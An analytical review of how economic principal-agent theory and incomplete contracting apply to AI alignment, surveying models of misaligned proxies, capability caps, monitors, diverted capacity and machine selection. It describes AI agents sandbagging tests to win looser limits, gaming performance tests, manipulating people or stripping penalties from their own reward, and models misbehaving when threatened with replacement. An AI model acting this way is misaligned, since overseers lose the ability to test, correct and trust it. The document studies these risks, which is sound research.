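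In Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's work on authority, an agent that expects a well-informed boss to overrule it has less reason to find things out, so the boss can sometimes do better by staying uninformed. People need information to oversee an AI system, but the system's beliefs about what they know may affect what it learns and what it shares with them. Changing a system's reward after training raises another problem. A worker can demand payment for giving up a contract that has turned out badly, and the old contract sets the starting point for bargaining. Designers might similarly have to offer a strongly strategic system something in return for accepting a new reward, so they should choose the first reward with later changes in mind.

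### Boxes, a vase and implied terms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the deeper lesson comes from legal scholars, who have long argued that people can rely on incomplete contracts because law and culture fill the gaps. They illustrate this with an example from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and other AI researchers. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, but when it starts work, a vase of water is in its path. Its reward depends only on boxes, so it knocks the vase over.

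Suppose the robot earns 1 for each box and can move ten boxes an hour in a straight line, or eight if it goes around the vase, so the straight path is worth 10 and the detour 8. A human mover with the same written contract would take the detour, because her contract also has implied terms. Her employer might charge her for the broken vase or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she might feel ashamed. If she expects these consequences to cost her the equivalent of 50, the straight path is worth −40 to her.

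Implied terms depend on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase. If the patients hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery, the answer may change again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider building a community's values into the robot as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they want the robot to predict whether the community would judge an action wrongful in the circumstances, and to count that judgment as a loss. If the loss is 50 and the robot thinks condemnation has probability *p*, the straight path is worth 10 − 50*p*, and the robot should go around the vase whenever *p* is above 4%. In the medical emergency, *p* would be close to zero, so the robot would go straight on.

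Fines and lost business seem hard to apply to a robot, so the proposal depends on something like conscience. People learn to feel guilt or shame when they imagine others judging them, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers could build something similar into AI systems. They distinguish this from teaching a system one person's preferences, because the system would have to predict how a group judges conduct. They present the idea as a conjecture and a research programme, without testing it experimentally.

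### Different questions for economics

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask how to design an AI system that does what people want. Carlier and Davidson ask whether economists' findings make an AI catastrophe more or less plausible. Answering one question may do little to answer the other. Even the best estimate of AI agents' rents would not show a designer how to make a robot avoid a vase. Likewise, showing that rewards always have gaps does not show that the gaps lead to disaster. Hanson could reply that human contracts also have gaps and that delegation usually goes well anyway.

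The two works also use different economics. In the worked example, the principal has foreseen everything and loses money only because the agent's effort is hidden. The robot can knock over the vase while its owner watches. It gains the reward for two boxes and the owner loses a vase, a small example of Carlier and Davidson's complaint that rent is too narrow a measure of what can go wrong.

Institutions have a larger role in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account. Carlier and Davidson treat courts as enforcers of agreements and ask whether courts could still do this if the agent were a powerful AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that courts and customs also supply much of an agreement's meaning. Human agents bring these implied terms to every job, but a system rewarded only for boxes does not. This difference is relevant to Hanson's challenge, which asked for a reason to think AI differs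 from the cases economists have studied. It does not establish how large the losses would be or that they would grow as agents became more capable.

Both pairs of authors nevertheless see a real resemblance between delegating to people and delegating to AI, and think economists' results need adapting before anyone applies them. Neither pair thinks it matters much that AI systems work without wages. But they would judge their own success differently. Carlier and Davidson hoped for models that show how much AI agents could extract, while Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped for systems that can read a community's norms and act on them.

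### Whether the review's doubts apply to implied terms

Carlier and Davidson's doubts about modelling unawareness apply to the multitasking remedy. The school in the example knows that creative work matters but can't measure it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield extend the result to a designer who thinks of fetching coffee as one task when it is really two, fetching coffee and not harming anyone in the break room. A designer who has overlooked the second task has no particular reason to weaken the reward for the first. The property-rights models have a similar limitation, because the parties can work out what each division of ownership is likely to earn them, even though they can't write future decisions into a contract.

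Implied terms are more promising because the principal doesn't have to foresee the harmful action. In the earlier example of unawareness, the harmful route was worth 15 more to the agent than honest effort. If the agent also counted a loss of more than 15 for doing something people would condemn, it would choose honest effort, and the principal would get 140 on average instead of losing 825. A more capable agent might be safer in this respect, since it would be better at foreseeing the harm.

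Carlier and Davidson cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that shows what this would require. Someone asks a machine to reverse ocean acidification. It develops a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate. No law or custom mentions the catalyst, but a machine that foresaw the result could easily predict what people would think of it.

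The machine's designers would also have to specify or train it to give that prediction enough weight, and they would face all the problems that leave gaps in reward functions. A model of contracts can't establish whether a system has learned to care about people's judgment in new situations, just as an agency model couldn't test LeCun's list of safety terms. Replacing a list of prohibitions with one general term makes omissions less likely, but a mistake in that term could affect everything the system does.

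The review's doubts about enforceability apply mainly to penalties that other people impose. A robot that avoided the vase only to keep its job would have no reason to avoid it once it no longer needed the job. A loss built into the robot's own goals does not depend on a court or a future employer, which brings the proposal close to Filan's metaphorical use of "contract". However, a strongly strategic system might manipulate people into changing what they consider wrongful, or remove the loss from its own reward. The proposal is therefore most convincing for systems that people can still correct, and offers much less against the sudden catastrophe that Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared.

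### Later use of the two texts

Interest in the review came mostly from the community in which it appeared. The Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's research digest, covered the subject within weeks. According to the list of links on *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, issue 88 came out on 27 February 2020 under the title "How the principal-agent literature relates to AI risk". The title gave the subject prominence, but it doesn't show that Shah agreed with the review's conclusions.

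Ben Garfinkel gave the clearest endorsement. In July 2020, answering questions about an earlier podcast interview, he said Carlier and Davidson had done good work in response to Hanson's critique and that he was "pretty persuaded" by their conclusion. He quoted that conclusion at length, including the part about modelling rents, and added that there was more thinking to do. His opinion carries some weight because he had his own doubts about Christiano's scenario, but he was not an independent reader. He had commented on a draft of the review and contributed one of its arguments.

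Later that month, a summary of the debate over Christiano's essay linked to the review without describing its argument. Asya Bergal, who had interviewed Hanson for AI Impacts, was by then helping to manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk. In the fund's *September 2020* (2020) grant report, she called Carlier's work on the agency literature "useful and thoughtfully done" and took it as evidence that Carlier could collaborate with prominent researchers. The review helped Carlier win a $5,000 grant, which was primarily for a survey of the arguments that lead top researchers to work on existential risk from AI and did not fund the new economic models that the review recommended.

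Two posts from November 2021 and January 2022 come closer to the review's subject. They consider how a rich patient should pay a greedy doctor who knows far more about medicine. In one simulation, the writer paid an artificial doctor whenever it recommended treatment, and it learned to recommend treatment most of the time regardless of the patient's health. The patient is a principal weaker than the agent, a case Carlier and Davidson had rarely found in economics. Both posts link to the review, but neither discusses its findings or builds on its proposal about rents. The review is still easy to find on LessWrong, where it is listed first among the posts on the *Principal-Agent Problems* page.

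Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper has a clearer place in academic work. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses economic theory and the law of agency to study AI systems that carry out tasks for people. He calls the paper and Hadfield-Menell's 2021 doctoral dissertation the "most important contributions on this topic to date", but notes that neither discusses the common law of agency and that both predate the current way of building AI agents. The second point matters for the vase example, because systems trained on large amounts of human writing have a great deal of information about what people condemn. For these systems, the harder part of the proposal may be getting them to act on that information.

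The *Notre Dame Law Review* published Kolt's article in August 2026. His praise is good evidence that the paper matters to legal scholars, though he too was not entirely independent, since he thanks Gillian Hadfield for comments on his article. His introductory notes on earlier legal and technical research into artificial agents do not list the review. Law professors seldom cite forum posts, so the omission is weak evidence about the quality of the review's argument.

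Other researchers have made the same comparison between AI and delegation. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), for example, applies it to AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals. The resemblance alone is not evidence that either earlier text influenced that work, because the underlying ideas had been widely available in economics for decades.

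## What later economic models and experiments add

Hanson asked for a model in which a gap in intelligence causes large losses, and Carlier and Davidson asked for models of the rents AI agents could earn. Economists and computer scientists have since written models of both kinds, most of them in 2026. The models differ in how much of the danger is derived rather than assumed.

### Losses that grow with capability

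*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose proxy objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. Because resources are limited, the robot can eventually improve the included attributes only by making the omitted ones worse.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, a system starting from that state would raise both to about 7.1 and let the other two fall to zero. The proxy would rise from 10 to 14.1, but the total value would fall from 20 to 14.1.

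The loss in this case is limited because the neglected attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that losses can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. The result applies to any fixed proxy that omits an attribute, whatever method the robot uses to pursue it.

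Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy is incomplete and derive the resulting loss. They also assume that the person cannot predict how the robot will behave, sets the objective once and never intervenes. They prove that the person can steadily improve outcomes by replacing the proxy at regular intervals, provided the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly. People usually manage employees in roughly this way, so the theorem about loss is not enough on its own to answer Hanson.

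In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) come closer to the model Hanson wanted, because they keep the objective fixed and study what happens as the agent becomes more competent. The objective scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. An agent that acts at random does little harm. At an electricity company, for example, it would struggle to get a single change accepted into the software that runs the grid. A highly capable agent finds the outcome with the highest possible score, which may be nothing like what the designer intended. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold that is no higher than the value people had before they deployed the AI.

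A better objective would help, but Marklund and colleagues argue that specifying one for a sufficiently advanced agent takes an impractically large amount of information. If only one in a million of the outcomes an agent could bring about is acceptable, picking out an acceptable one takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The rarer acceptable outcomes are, the more answers the designer has to supply. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

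In this model, the same objective is harmless in a weak agent and disastrous in a strong one, which is what Hanson said was missing. Its conclusion is also less immediate than that of Garrett's carbon-cutting AI example, since it links safety to an amount of information. But the model relies on the strong assumptions that almost all the outcomes open to a capable agent are bad, and that the designer fixes the objective without knowing what the agent's environment will make possible. The second assumption is a form of unawareness. The model therefore shows that a capability gap is dangerous when combined with unawareness and an objective nobody corrects, but not that the gap is dangerous alone.

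Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study a designer who tests an agent and then caps its actions, for example with a spending limit. The designer knows neither how capable the agent is nor how far its aims differ from people's. An agent can hide its ability by failing a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot pass a test that is beyond its ability.

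In their example, the ideal action lies between 0 and 1, and an agent with bias *b* wants to overshoot it by *b*. The best cap for an agent with a known bias is 1 − *b*. Suppose a weak agent can act only up to 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1, while a strong agent can act up to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. A designer who could tell them apart would let the weak agent use its full 0.8 and cap the strong agent at 0.6. The strong agent would therefore deliberately fail the test to get the looser cap. If the biases were swapped, the strong agent would get a cap of 0.9 and the weak agent a cap of 0.6, but the weak agent could not pass the test to get the looser cap.

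Bergemann and colleagues find that, in general, tests are as good as full knowledge if bias falls as capability rises, and add nothing if bias rises with capability. They assume how bias varies with capability, so their results don't show which case applies to real systems. The model also leaves out unawareness, since the designer knows what actions might be possible and can enforce the cap.

Another of their examples has a weak monitor supervising a strong agent, close to the case that Carlier and Davidson could hardly find in economics. The monitor does not know the facts the job depends on and cannot do the job itself, but it can see the strong agent's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues show that the designer can offer the monitor a set of reward schedules from which it will always choose one that leads the strong agent to do exactly what people want,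 even if the monitor is biased too. A weaker supervisor therefore need not cause large losses. However, this monitor reasons perfectly about incentives and lacks only information and skill, so the example does not cover a supervisor who cannot work out the consequences of its own choices.

### Pinter's model of diverted capacity

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, considers a whole economy of firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent puts part of its firm's capacity into useful work and diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. The owner then hires workers, who produce more when they have more useful AI work to combine with their own. The agent chooses *b* to maximise

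*m* × profit + *f*(*b*), where *f*(*b*) = *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

Here *f*(*b*) is a proxy score that the agent values but the owner does not. The weight *ψ* measures how much the agent cares about the score, and *b*₀ affects how quickly the benefit of further diversion declines. The term *m* is the expected share of income left after accounting for the risk of a common loss, an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output. If the event has probability *q* and leaves a fraction *ρ* of output, then *m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq*. For example, a 25% chance of an event that leaves people with 20% of their income gives an *m* of 0.8.

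An agent that diverts anything will continue until the profit it gives up matches the gain in its score:

*m* × marginal profit = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*).

Suppose each additional unit of useful capacity adds 2 to profit, with *ψ* = 10 and *b*₀ = 1. When there is no risk of a common loss, *m* is 1 and the agent diverts 4 units, because 10/(1 + 4) = 2. If *m* falls to 0.8, the marginal reward for useful capacity falls to 1.6 and the agent diverts 5.25 units. Diversion rises because Pinter assumes that the common loss makes useful work less rewarding but does not change the value of the proxy score. If the common loss also reduced the value of the score by 20%, the agent would still divert 4 units. With *m* at 1 and *ψ* at 2 or less, it would divert nothing, so an agent can have a misaligned objective without acting on it.

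In the full model, marginal profit also changes. When agents throughout the economy divert more, firms have less useful AI work and want fewer workers. Wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful capacity becomes more profitable. If this raised marginal profit from 2 to 2.2 in the example, the agent would divert 4.68 units instead of 5.25. Pinter calls this effect, which reduces the increase in diversion but doesn't cancel it, price discipline.

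Shared risk has the opposite effect, because Pinter assumes that a common loss becomes more likely as total diversion rises. More diversion lowers *m*, and a lower *m* encourages more diversion. If this feedback is strong enough, expectations can be self-fulfilling. In one of Pinter's illustrations, the same economy has three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, although the middle one is unstable. The common loss destroys 99% of output. Its probability is about 14% in the lowest-diversion equilibrium and about 99% in the highest, even though the agents have the same objective and abilities in both.

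Firms can also install too much AI, because each owner ignores the effect on wages and shared risk. In a one-sector example, people would be best off with about 14% less capacity than firms install. The result can reverse with two sectors, since expanding one can raise the price of the other's product and draw its agents back to useful work.

To gauge realistic magnitudes, Pinter asked four AI models to suggest parameters for a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms over one year. The central values in each of their twelve responses imply a single outcome, in which agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and the probability of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The low diversion mostly reflects the inputs, because nearly all the responses directly estimated that agents would divert 1% to 6.5% without shared risk, and the feedback added at most 0.13 percentage points. The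 AI models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply common-loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. These figures are AI models' guesses about AI agents, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory.

Pinter's model can produce enormous losses, but these losses do not come from a capability gap, so the model does not meet Hanson's demand. The owner knows the agent's objective and correctly predicts its response, but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity. Pinter assumes both the misalignment, which enters through the proxy score, and the link between diversion and disaster.

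### Rents that models can now calculate

Diverted capacity resembles the kind of rent Carlier and Davidson imagined when they suggested that computing power could replace a wage. Pinter does not make this comparison, and it is only partly right. The agent does gain at the owner's expense, since diverting 4 units in the example costs the owner 8 in profit. But an agency rent comes from what the principal cannot observe, and Pinter leaves out private information. The agent also uses up the capacity on its score and saves none of it. In a version of the model where capacity builds up over time, households own all of it, so the agents never accumulate the wealth they would need in Christiano's scenario.

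*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) presents a model that contains a rent in the usual sense. An agent chooses which language model to use and how many tokens (small pieces of text) to let it process. The agent pays for the tokens, and each additional token improves accuracy by less. The principal sees only the quality of the result and gives the agent a share of its value.

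Suppose the only available language model can approach but not reach 80% accuracy, and the agent will not work for a share of 4% or less. According to Sreenivas and Larson's formula, the principal should offer a share of 20%, the square root of 0.04. The agent then buys enough tokens to reach 64% accuracy. If each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1, the agent receives 12.8 and the principal keeps 51.2. The agent spends about 5.1 on tokens, which leaves it a rent of about 7.7. As in the original worked example, the agent keeps this rent because the principal cannot see its choices or charge it a fee in advance.

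Sreenivas and Larson measured how accuracy rises with tokens for six pairings of publicly available language models, using mathematics problems and questions from many academic subjects. Two simple learning algorithms then acted as principal and agent. They tried different choices, repeated those with high payoffs, and settled close to the predicted contract. Sreenivas and Larson measured the accuracy curves but assumed the conflict over token costs, and no language model negotiated a contract or tried to earn a rent.

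*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) offers a more general theory of what an agent can gain over a long relationship. The agent earns an information rent because it knows things about itself that the designer does not, and a verification rent because tests limit what it can claim about its abilities. Hidden actions also restrict what the designer can get the agent to do. In one simple case, the distortion from hidden information shrinks over time, but the distortion from hidden actions may not. Tian takes this as a reason to grant autonomy in stages. The theory assumes that the agent has private aims and abilities, and it does not estimate rents for any real system.

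A rent might also cost the principal nothing, because, as Bergemann and colleagues note, raising an AI agent's reward need not cost money. If the bonus of 25 in the original worked example were only a number in a training program, the principal would keep the full 160 that the project yields on average, and the agent would be no richer. Economists can now calculate AI agents' rents, as Carlier and Davidson hoped, but only after assuming what the agents value and whether they can keep it. The size of these rents in practice is still unknown.

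### Selection among AI systems

AI systems could also gain influence without anyone paying them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software determines how the machine divides its output between the two, and is copied to the machines it builds. An efficient machine builds just enough new machines to replace itself. Small copying errors sometimes produce software that makes slightly more machines and fewer goods.

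If buyers can tell exactly what software a machine runs, the price of these self-promoting machines falls and they die out. If buyers have only an imperfect signal of performance, however precise, the only stable outcome is an economy where machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing. This is because, as errors get smaller, the market penalty shrinks faster than the reproductive advantage. Suppose an error of size *e* gives an advantage of *e* and a penalty of 100*e*². At an error of 0.1, the penalty is 1, ten times the advantage, but at 0.001 it is 0.0001, a tenth of the advantage, so the faulty software spreads.

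Ely and Szentes assume that small errors occur and show that, in their model, these lead to catastrophe. Their machines are not cleverer than people and have no plan to take over, so the model does not address Hanson's question about smarter agents. It does support Christiano's more general worry that systems which gain influence will displace those that do not. The result is so extreme partly because prices are the only defence in the model, where nobody inspects machines in other ways or resets software that has drifted.

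Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, studies similar pressure in a farming game where agents plant, trade and expand. A written constitution describes each agent's preferences, and a language model interprets it. Chassang assumes that agents that look after people expand more slowly and so tend to lose ground, and asks whether alignment can survive this pressure. Agents that enforce norms pragmatically appear more promising than simply altruistic ones.

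### Experiments with language models

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* applies agency theory to systems in which one AI agent assigns work to others. The supervising agent may not see what its subordinates have read or the reasoning behind their answers, and a model's behavior is hard to predict from its internal parameters. These are reasons to expect hidden information even when every party is a machine. Its evidence of conflicting aims comes from other researchers' experiments, including some in which models threatened with replacement behaved in misaligned ways. The paper does not measure how much a supervisor loses as its subordinates become more capable.

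Researchers have put language models into principal-agent games since at least 2023 (Phelps and Ranson). In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested whether incentives improve the work of AI assistants, using two language models and 60 tasks with checkable answers in 240 runs. Wording meant to motivate the models had no detectable effect on success (*p* = 0.62). A policy that controlled the resources available to them raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100% (*p* = 0.008), at 4.8 times the cost. The policy therefore made success more reliable but produced fewer successes per dollar, which would have increased only if the original success rate had been below 21%.

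These results complicate the idea that computing power could replace a wage. The extra resources helped the models do the work, but the experiment does not show that the models wanted them. Su also reports that, in a simulation with no language models, a system of incentives and checks reduced the rate of gaming from 33% to 11.5%. The simulated agent claims success whenever a bonus is available and nobody checks, so Su assumes the misalignment.

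Neither Su's experiment nor Sreenivas and Larson's keeps the supervisor the same while making the agent more capable. That comparison would test Hanson's claim about smarter agents most directly, if researchers also measured the supervisor's losses.
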